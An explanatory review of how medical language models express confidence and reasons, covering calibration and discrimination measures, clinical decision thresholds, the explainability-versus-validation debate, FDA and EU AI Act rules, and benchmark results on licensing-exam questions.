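# Expressed uncertainty and stated reasoning in medical language models

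## Terms and measures for a model's expressed uncertainty

A language model is a computer program that continues a text. At each step it computes a probability for every candidate next piece of text (a token, usually a word or part of a word), picks one, appends it and starts again, until the answer is complete. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text, so a doctor can give it a chest X-ray or a photograph of a retina together with a question. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, list question answering about images, radiology reports and diagnostic support among the medical uses that developers are exploring. (VQA stands for visual question answering, a test in which a model answers questions about an image.)

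A medical language model's answers can be wrong, and the reader often cannot check them on the spot. An answer such as "probably pneumonia, about 70%, because of the shadow at the base of the right lung" also includes a degree of certainty and a reason. Both would help the reader if they were reliable, but nothing in how the model works guarantees that they are. The model generates them by the same token-by-token process as the diagnosis.

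### Where doubt can be read

The most direct signal is stated confidence, often called "verbalized confidence" in papers, which is the certainty a model reports in its own output, as a number or in words. A user can ask for it along with the answer or afterwards. In *Mind the Gap*, a test of language models on clinical questions, Testoni and Calixto (2025) asked afterwards, giving each model the question and its answer and requesting a certainty score. The method works with any chatbot and is inexpensive. Its weakness, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, is that the number mixes whether the model has any internal signal of doubt with whether it puts that signal into words accurately. The number also changes with the phrasing of the request.

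Hedges are words or phrases that mark doubt, such as "probably" or "cannot exclude", and are very common in radiologists' reports. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also covers implicit markers of confidence, such as extensive detail or a mention of someone's expertise, which can make an answer sound more certain without any claim about certainty. Abstention goes further than hedging because the model declines to answer or passes the case to a person.

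Other signals lie outside the wording of the answer. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the text that gives its answer. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$ made up of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$, it is the product

$$P(a \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q) \times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \times \dots \times P(a_T \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{T-1}).$$

Each term in the product is the probability of one token, given the question and the tokens before it. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Long answers get very small products regardless of their quality, so researchers often take the $T$-th root for an answer of $T$ tokens, which gives 0.71 here. On a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single letter and its probability is fairly simple to interpret. In a free-text answer, the probability also depends on the wording. A model may split its probability between "heart attack" and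 "myocardial infarction" and appear unsure of the diagnosis, even though both phrases name the same one.

Sample consistency avoids that problem by comparing whole answers. It is how often a model gives the same answer, in meaning, when someone asks repeatedly. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simple version: ten answers per question, with the share that match the most frequent one as the score. If seven of the ten name a heart attack, in whatever words, the score is 0.7. A related measure, semantic entropy, sorts the answers into groups by meaning and computes how widely they scatter:

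$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Ten answers with one meaning give zero, and more scatter gives a higher value. Both measures have an obvious blind spot, which is the error a model repeats every time.

### What a chatbot user can see

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for medical consultations, compares 27 methods of estimating confidence. Four ask the model how confident it is. The other 23 use signals that patients never see, either token probabilities (ten methods) or consistency between answers (thirteen).

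The user of a commercial chatbot sees text, which includes hedges, abstentions and, if the user asks for it, stated confidence. A patient could check sample consistency by asking the same question in several fresh conversations and judging whether the replies agree, though few people will do this ten times.

Only developers have access to token probabilities, and that access has narrowed. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) showed programmers how to request the log probability of each token and of a few of the most likely alternatives. Since then, companies have moved to reasoning models, which write a long working text before they answer. Microsoft, which sells cloud access to OpenAI's models, listed log probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models in its July 2025 documentation. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message to the same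 effect, but some users there report that they still obtained the values from several GPT-5 models with reasoning switched off. According to OpenAI's guide as of November 2026, however, GPT-6.2 Astra, its recommended model for most reasoning work, rejects any request to switch reasoning off. If the restriction on reasoning models still holds, outside researchers cannot obtain that model's token probabilities.

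Studies of token probability rely heavily on models that anyone can download and run, and their results may not carry over to the products patients use. The companies behind those products publish little about whether their models' confidence matches their accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no such information in the public technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They present this as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

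### Doubt that lies in the case and doubt that lies in the model

A model can have good reason to be uncertain in two kinds of cases. In the first, the image may be blurred or the symptoms may fit several diseases equally well, so a panel of specialists would hesitate too. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. In the second, the case may be clear to a specialist, but the model's training data included too few similar cases. This is epistemic uncertainty.

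Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend that a model abstain when the input is ambiguous, and that it search for further information or be trained more when it lacks knowledge. They describe uncertainty from ambiguous input as irreducible. This is true for a fixed input, but in a clinic a nurse can retake a blurred photograph and a doctor can order another test. A stated confidence of "60%" is not enough to choose between these remedies, because neither the number nor the standard measures of its quality separate the two sources of uncertainty. Sample consistency has the same problem, since answers may vary because the question is ambiguous or because the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Some methods do try to isolate the model's share of the uncertainty, for example ensembles, in which several models judge the same image.

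### Calibration

Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Of all the answers a model gives at 80%, 80% should be right:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

A model's overconfidence gap is its mean stated confidence minus its accuracy. For example, if a model answers ten questions with a stated confidence of 90% on each and gets six right, the gap is 90 − 60 = 30 percentage points.

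The gap is easy to grasp but can hide errors that cancel, as when a model is too sure on hard questions and too hesitant on easy ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) deals with this by sorting the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and averaging the mismatch within each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

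$|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence within the bin. In the example, all ten answers fall into one bin, so ECE is 0.30, the same as the gap. ECE depends on where the researcher draws the bins. Byun and colleagues add that it becomes unreliable for badly overconfident models, because nearly all their scores fall into the bins next to 100%. They prefer bins that each hold the same number of answers, and report the resulting measure as adaptive calibration error.

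The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower score is better. In the example, the six right answers contribute 0.01 each and the four wrong ones 0.81 each, for an average of 0.33.

### Discrimination

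If we relabel all ten answers as 60%, calibration is perfect because six of the ten are right, and the gap and the ECE both drop to zero. But ten identical scores don't help a doctor decide which four answers to distrust.

What the scores lack is discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

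$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}}).$$

An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. With ten equal scores, every comparison is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5 both before and after the relabelling. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes this degenerate case, in which ECE is zero but ranking is at chance level, as a reason to report the two measures together.

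The table adds two more invented sets of scores. In all four sets the model gives ten answers and six are right.

| Confidence stated | Overconfidence gap | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 30 points | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 points | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 points | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
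| 99% on the six right, 95% on the four wrong | 37 points | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The Brier score depends on both properties and can be split into a part for each. For the model that states 90% throughout, 0.09 of the 0.33 comes from poor calibration (the square of the 0.30 gap) and 0.24 from the failure to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Relabelling removes only the 0.09.

The scores of 99% and 95% look worst on three of the four measures, but they are the easiest to correct. Anyone with a set of cases whose answers are known can learn that "95%" from this model means "wrong" and adjust the scores accordingly, which is called post-hoc calibration. Common methods, such as Platt scaling, preserve the order of the scores and so don't change AUROC. Post-hoc calibration can't make the flat 60% distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because any function of a constant is also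 constant. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployed systems. That is hard to accept for a clinic that wants to know which cases a person should review, though they are right that a reader who sees one score on one answer relies on that score matching the probability that the answer is correct.

A model can have a high AUROC and still be poorly calibrated. In Testoni and Calixto's tests on clinical questions, the small model Llama-3.2-3B had the highest AUROC of the models tested but was among the worst calibrated.

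### Selective prediction

Discrimination pays off when the model answers only the cases above a confidence cut-off and leaves the others to a person. This is selective prediction, and two numbers describe it: coverage, the share of cases the model answers, and the accuracy on those cases. For a cut-off $\tau$ and confidence $c_i$ on case $i$,

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : c_i \ge \tau\}|}{N}, \qquad \text{accuracy}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : c_i \ge \tau,\ y_i = 1\}|}{|\{i : c_i \ge \tau\}|}.$$

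If the model scores five of the ten answers at 80% and the other five at 40%, a cut-off at 50% keeps the first five, and four of those are right. Accuracy on the answers kept is 80%, up from 60% for all ten, but a person must handle the other five questions. If the model scores every answer at 60%, a cut-off can only accept all of them or none.

Calibration describes a population of cases, as *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) stresses, so a model can be calibrated on average but overconfident on rare diseases, or lose its calibration in a hospital with sicker patients. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. Six correct answers out of ten, for example, are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 31% to 83%. All these measures require marking each answer right or wrong, which is much harder for a paragraph of radiology than for a multiple-choice question.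 They also weight all errors equally, so a missed cancer counts no more than a mistake about the plane of the scan.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

The reasons a model gives need a separate test. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia because a label on the X-ray shows that it came from intensive care, but then describes a shadow in the lung. A radiologist may find that reason convincing even though it played no part in the answer, and reading the explanation more carefully will not reveal this. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation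 simplifies. Researchers estimate it indirectly, for example by altering the reasons and checking whether the answer changes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that some papers use "faithful" for output that stays true to the image or text the model was given. That is a separate property, better called grounding. Commercial reasoning models are harder to test because OpenAI does not return the raw reasoning text, and Microsoft offers developers a summary of it that does not appear for every request.

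## Why clinicians need confidence they can check: the arguments

### The treatment threshold

A doctor often has to decide about treatment before the diagnosis is certain. In 1975 Pauker and Kassirer published a method for such decisions in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It gives a therapeutic threshold, the probability of disease above which it is better to treat and below which it is better to withhold treatment.

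The threshold depends on two quantities. The benefit $B$ is what a patient who has the disease gains from treatment, compared with going untreated. The harm $H$ is what a patient without the disease loses by receiving the treatment anyway. If the probability of disease is $p$, treatment brings an average gain of $pB$ and an average loss of $(1-p)H$, so treating is better when

$$pB > (1-p)H, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{H}{H+B}.$$

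The threshold is low for a safe and effective drug and high for a risky operation that helps little. Benefit and harm must be measured in the same units, but they can include more than health. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* also counts monetary costs and psychosocial harms. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies the same idea to decisions other than treatment, such as referring a patient to a higher level of care.

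In an invented case, the harm is 1 and the benefit is 3, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. A model reports that it is "95% sure" a patient does not have the disease. Taken at face value, that leaves a 5% chance of disease, far below the threshold, so the doctor withholds treatment. But if such statements from this model are right only 65% of the time, 35 of every 100 patients who get this answer have the disease.

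| Patients with the disease, per 100 | Cost of withholding treatment from all | Cost of treating all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (the stated figure) | 5 × 3 = 15 | 95 × 1 = 95 |
| 35 (the actual figure) | 35 × 3 = 105 | 65 × 1 = 65 |

The stated figure reverses the right decision. A doctor who believes it incurs a cost of 105 where treating everyone would have cost 65.

Overconfidence doesn't always lead to the wrong decision. If the statements proved right 80% of the time, withholding treatment would cause 60 units of harm and treating would cause 80, so the doctor would still be right to withhold, even though the model overstated its confidence by 15 points. The error matters when the stated and true probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold. That threshold differs between treatments, so no single level of calibration error is acceptable for all clinical uses. A model might be reliable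 enough for deciding on a follow-up appointment but not for ruling out a heart attack.

Doctors can usually order a test before they decide. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added this option, which replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats above the upper one, and tests first only in between. If a test in the same example detects 90% of patients with the disease, correctly rules it out in 90% of those without it, and causes each patient 0.1 units of harm, the two thresholds are about 7% and 67%. At the true probability of 35%, testing everyone and treating those who test positive leads to only 27 units of harm: 10 from the tests, 10.5 from missed cases and 6.5 from needless treatment. But the model's estimate of 5% is below the lower threshold, so a doctor who accepts it will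 not order the test that could have revealed the mistake.

The same arithmetic applies to abstention. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) describes a scoring rule that gives no penalty for a right answer, a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and a penalty $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for an abstention. Under this rule, a model should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, a model that estimates its chance of error at 5% will answer. If its real error rate in such cases is 35%, its average penalty is higher than if it had passed them all to a person.

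Recalibration would prevent some of the harm. If every "95% sure" were corrected to 65%, the doctor would treat all 100 patients, with 65 units of harm from needless treatment. A model with better discrimination would prevent more. If it divided the same 100 people into 50 with a 10% chance of disease and 50 with a 60% chance, the doctor would treat only the higher-risk half. Five missed cases would count for 15 units of harm and twenty needless treatments for 20, for a total of 35. Both sets of probabilities are calibrated, but the second would prevent nearly twice as much harm.

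### When a calibrated number falls short

Radiologists at one hospital wanted a model that could use CT scans to sort thymus tumours, which are rare, by risk. According to *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology*, once they had the model, their main question was how sure they could be of its prediction for a new patient, given that nobody could enlarge the dataset. A calibrated probability answers part of that question, and the argument that clinicians also need reasons starts from the part it leaves unanswered.

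Calibration is a property of groups. Kompa and colleagues illustrate this with conformal inference, which gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of one and guarantees that the set includes the true diagnosis in, say, 90% of cases. That 90% is an average over all patients, so it could be 94% for 900 patients with a common presentation and 54% for 100 with a rare one. Doctors would prefer a guarantee that holds for the patient in front of them, but such a guarantee is impossible in general without assumptions about how the data are distributed. Kompa and colleagues compare the two guarantees to the average five-year survival rate for a cancer and a rate predicted from one patient's clinical features.

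Someone has to judge whether a patient resembles the ones on whom the model's confidence proved reliable. Kompa and colleagues say a good model should become less certain about unfamiliar cases, such as a patient whose organs are mirrored left to right. That is reasonable, but a doctor can't assume that a given model does this. The doctor needs to know whom the model was tested on and which features of the current case it used.

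The doctor also needs to know whether the doubt comes from the image, the history or the model, and cannot tell from a bare "60%". Kompa and colleagues resampled a heart disease dataset 1,000 times, fitted a simple risk model to each version and compared the predictions for two patients. The mean risks were similar, at 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation was 15.3 percentage points for one patient and 7.6 for the other. Kompa and colleagues would seek more information on the patient with the wider spread before deciding. The spread makes no difference to a doctor who must decide at once whether to treat, because the threshold formula uses only the probability, but it is useful when there is still time to learn more.

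The doctor may also know facts that the model was not given. Suppose a model puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the doctor knows of a finding that is three times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. If the model was not given that finding, the doctor should multiply the odds of 1 to 4 by three. This gives 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%, above the 25% threshold. If the 20% already reflects the finding, multiplying would count it twice, and the probability should stay at 20%. (This assumes that the finding is independent of the other evidence once we know whether the patient has the disease.) The correct treatment therefore depends on which facts went into the number, even when the number is perfectly calibrated.

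If these premises hold, a clinician needs more than a probability, but the premises don't all require the same kind of explanation. A list of the model's inputs prevents the clinician from counting the same evidence twice, and a description of the test population helps the clinician judge whether the patient is typical. Neither explains how the model computed its answer. Only finding where doubt arises inside the model clearly requires an account of the model's processing, which is the hardest kind of explanation to supply.

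### The dispute over explanation and validation

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that explaining such models after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that developers should instead build interpretable models, whose workings are open to inspection. A simple example is a short points score that a doctor can add up by hand. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. The rule would probably keep black boxes out of nearly all such decisions.

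The rule has some force for medical language models. If a points score predicts heart disease risk as well as a chatbot does, a clinic has little reason to use the chatbot for that task. But no points score can read a referral letter or draft a radiology report. A deployer could meet Rudin's burden of proof fairly easily for these tasks, and the clinic would then have to use a black box or do the work by hand. Asking the black box to write out its reasons does not make it interpretable in her sense, because the same opaque process produces the text.

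Opponents of this view argue that medicine needs explanations less than its advocates suppose. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Trials showing that these drugs help were enough to justify using them. By this reasoning, doctors should also accept a model that has proved accurate in careful trials, and rejecting it for a less accurate one that is easier to understand would harm some patients.

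The comparison is fair for a model with one narrow task, such as detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, but less so for a general language model. An aspirin tablet has a fixed composition, a dose and a list of uses, so we can use a trial to predict what the next tablet will do. A chatbot receives a different question each time, in different words, and its maker may replace the underlying model between the trial and the consultation. Those who put validation first also want regulators to restrict each system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as they approve drugs for specific uses, but a chatbot that answers any medical question does not fit that scheme.

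Another objection is that convincing reasons have harmed patients. For decades surgeons preferred radical mastectomy because removing as much breast tissue as possible seemed certain to stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. High-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants for advanced breast cancer had a similar history. Both cases are good reasons not to accept an explanation in place of outcome data, especially from a language model, which can write a fluent rationale for almost any answer. But neither case shows that doctors would be better off with outcome data alone.

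A harder objection to answer is that human experts aren't transparent either. When physicians adapt a treatment to an older patient with several diseases, they rely partly on experience they can't fully put into words, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be the ones that led to the decision. Physicians bear professional responsibility and can answer follow-up questions, as chatbots also can, but neither makes a stated reason true. The objection is a reason to hold people and models to the same standard, but not to lower it.

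The two sides interpret one much-discussed case in opposite ways. A neural network that predicted death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than the general population. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. If hospitals had used the model to decide who could safely go home, it would have put these patients in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate but transparent model, in which they could correct the weight given to asthma.

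Defenders of validation reply that the network correctly predicted who dies under current care, which is what it had learned to predict. They say the mistake was using it for another purpose, and that each model should be validated for the exact decision it will support. They are right that models need this validation, but a test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the prediction about asthma, since those records also contain the effect of intensive care. A prospective trial would probably have revealed the danger, but only after some patients had been harmed. Someone who could see that the model treated asthma as protective could have stopped its use earlier. Both inspection and validation are needed here because they catch different errors.

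In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that existing explanation techniques are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or protection against bias in decisions about individual patients. They gave priority to rigorous validation. One common technique colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a model's output. The colours can show that the model relied on the lower right lung, but not whether it responded to signs of pneumonia there or to something irrelevant in the same place. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises a critique by Babic and colleagues, who call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works.

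These criticisms were mostly aimed at image classifiers and risk scores, but they apply at least as strongly to written rationales, which read more like a colleague's reasoning than a coloured patch does. Experiments have found cases where the stated reason did not produce the answer. Such a reason is worthless as a report on the model's processing, but it may still help by pointing to evidence. If a model names a shadow at the base of the right lung, the radiologist can look for it, and its absence is a warning whether or not the model relied on it. Finding the shadow proves less, since the model may have reached its answer another way.

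The debate continues. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to critics who question the reliability of explanation techniques and their place in guidelines and standards. The two camps are closer on confidence than their titles suggest. Beam co-wrote both *The false hope* and *Second opinion needed*, which calls for medical models that can express doubt, and the two positions are compatible. A validation study with enough patients and known outcomes can measure whether a model that states 95% confidence is right 95% of the time, but there is no comparably simple way to measure whether the reason it gives is the real one.

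For medical language models, there is a stronger case for putting validation first, because without it doctors have no good reason to trust either the model's stated confidence or its stated reasoning. But a validation study describes only the patients in it, so doctors still have to judge how its result applies to their own patient. A list of the model's inputs, a description of the tested population and findings they can look up in the image all help with that. A fluent account of the model's thinking is less useful than any of these until someone has tested whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

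### What US law asks

US law exempts software that supports clinical decisions from medical device regulation only if health professionals can review the basis for its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from device oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The official text, in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, sets several conditions for software that supports clinical decisions. It must display or analyse medical information, give recommendations to health professionals, and enable them to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software for a decision about an individual patient.

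Software that analyses a medical image cannot qualify for the exemption, however clear its explanations are. A vision-language model intended to read chest X-rays for diagnosis is therefore a device under the statute, but a model that works only from the radiologist's written report may be exempt. The FDA can bring exempt software back under regulation if it finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. In doing so, it must consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the software's advice.

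The FDA's current guidance on these conditions is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which dates from 29 January 2026 and is not binding, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). For the condition on independent review, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, identify the input data, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. It also recommends that the output include patient-specific information and any unknowns, such as missing or corrupted inputs. The FDA considers it helpful for the professional to see how the software applied its logic to the patient.

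One of the FDA's own examples shows how demanding this is. A hypothetical program reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, it comes with a summary of its performance, and the decision is not urgent. The program still fails because the doctor cannot tell which information it took from the record or the report, how independent the development and validation data were, how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

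The guidance thus combines one camp's demand for evidence of validation with the other's demand for an explanation of the case. Its four main recommendations do not include a probability for each answer or evidence that such probabilities are calibrated, so a developer could follow all of them without telling the doctor how often "95% sure" turns out to be right. The influence of particular variables is also easier to report for a points score than for a language model. A model can easily generate a paragraph about what influenced its answer, but the paragraph would serve the rule's purpose only if it were accurate.

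The exemption does not cover urgent decisions. The FDA thinks professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a time-critical recommendation, and that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not defined when a decision counts as time-critical.

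Software that gives recommendations to patients is also outside the exemption, and the FDA refers developers of such software to other policies. Covington, a law firm, lists consumer-facing tools among the subjects the new guidance does not address. The rule therefore gives patients no parallel right to review the basis of a chatbot's advice, though they have less medical knowledge than clinicians to question it with.

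### What EU law will ask

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is generally high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them, such as hospitals, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires oversight by people who are able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or disregard its output.

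These articles come closer than the US exemption to a general right to checkable output, since they also apply to image analysis. But they leave much of the detail to technical standards and don't require a calibrated probability for each answer. A provider could report average accuracy in the instructions without indicating how reliable any single answer is.

Neither article applies to medical devices yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, a year later than originally planned. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III, which in the 2024 text includes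 the triage of emergency patients. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

The dates are fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready. However, according to Legal 500, a system already on the market before its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital could therefore keep using an older diagnostic system that never had to meet Articles 13 and 14 alongside a newer one that did. Other rules, including the EU's existing medical device law, still apply in the meantime.

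### What argument leaves open

The 65% in the threshold example is invented. A real model's "95% sure" might be right 95% of the time, in which case the doctor who withheld treatment was correct. Likewise, the argument for stated reasons assumes that a model can give reasons that depend on the patient's image and record. Establishing that a particular model does so requires cases with known answers, rather than statutes or arguments about what clinicians need. Medical examination questions are the easiest such cases to obtain, so testing begins with them.

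## Stated confidence on medical examination questions

Examination questions come with answer keys, so researchers can easily compare a model's confidence with its correctness on thousands of items. Many researchers use the same public collections: MedQA, which includes questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and MedMCQA, which draws on medical examinations in India.

### Confidence when right and when wrong

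*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 questions from 2023 licensing examinations in internal medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, psychiatry, paediatrics and general surgery. GPT-4 reworded each question twice, bringing the total to 1,965, and two physicians checked a fifth of the questions for changes in meaning. Each model chose an answer and divided 100 percentage points of confidence among the four options.

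The models' mean stated confidence was 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. For the six least accurate models, the difference was 0.1 points. Llama-3-70B had the largest difference (59.5% against 53.6%), followed by GPT-4o (64.4% against 59.0%), although Omar and colleagues rank GPT-4o first in their abstract. Qwen2-7B was about two points more confident when it was wrong. The researchers don't report AUROC, but if their standard deviations are for individual answers and the confidence scores are roughly normally distributed, GPT-4o's difference corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60.

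They also found that less accurate models tended to be more confident. GPT-4o answered 74% of the questions correctly with a mean confidence of 63%, while Mixtral-8×7B answered 51% correctly with a mean confidence of 84%. The correlation between accuracy and confidence on correct answers was −0.40 (P = .001). That P value is consistent with about 60 data points, one per model and specialty, but the five points from each model are not independent. The published averages for the twelve models give a correlation of −0.43, with a 95% interval from about −0.80 to 0.20, so twelve models are too few to establish the pattern.

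GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B and two Claude models were instead underconfident, with stated confidence 3 to 11 points below their accuracy. The format may have contributed to this, since requiring a model to divide 100 points among four options could lead it to assign some to the alternatives.

In a larger comparison, Naderi and colleagues tested 48 models on 300 questions in the style of a gastroenterology board examination. Even the best-calibrated models, which included GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, had an AUROC of only about 0.6.

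*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on 100 MedMCQA questions from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered and explained its answer, then received the question and answer again and rated its certainty from 0 to 100. The brackets give standard deviations across specialties, which Boie and colleagues report instead of confidence intervals.

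| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% (4.3) | 0.063 (0.030) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% (3.3) | 0.094 (0.034) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% (4.7) | 0.060 (0.019) |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% (4.7) | 0.091 (0.038) |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% (6.5) | 0.127 (0.063) |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% (4.9) | 0.092 (0.040) |

With 2,000 questions, an accuracy near 90% has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 are effectively tied in accuracy. With only 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model that stated 90% confidence every time would have an average ECE of about 0.024 by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration lead over GPT-5 is therefore too small to be meaningful, but GPT-4o's worse calibration is probably real.

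Low calibration errors are easier to achieve at high accuracy. A model that stated 95% confidence on every question and got 91% right would have an ECE of 0.04, lower than any model in the table. Boie and colleagues do not report AUROC, so their results cannot show whether the newer models are better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They also incorrectly interpret an ECE of 0.10 as at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. A model that always states 70% and is right 60% of the time has the same ECE but makes no highly confident errors.

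### Token probability against stated confidence

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared models' stated confidence with the token probability of the answer letter in the same reply. They gave nine models 2,522 MedQA questions and asked for a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, in a fixed template with no other text. The study could not include Claude or Gemini because their makers did not provide token probabilities at the time.

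Accuracy ranged from 56.5% (95% interval 54.6–58.5) for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to 89.0% (87.7–90.2) for GPT-4o. Token probability was the better predictor of correctness for all nine models. These are the AUROCs for five of them, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 (0.67–0.73) | 0.87 (0.85–0.89) |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 (0.55–0.60) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
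| GPT-4 | 0.61 (0.58–0.63) | 0.82 (0.81–0.84) |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 (0.49–0.53) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 (0.51–0.53) | 0.70 (0.68–0.72) |

(The abstract gives slightly different values for stated confidence, 0.52 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.68 for GPT-4o.)

A clinic that kept only GPT-4o's answers above a cut-off would do better using token probability than stated confidence. The best cut-off on stated confidence, 92%, kept about 62% of the answers, and 95% of those were right. The best cut-off on token probability kept about 72%, and 98% of those were right. For GPT-3.5, a cut-off on stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, because 95% of the right answers and 91% of the wrong ones were above it. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, since Bentegeac and colleagues chose and evaluated each cut-off on the same questions.

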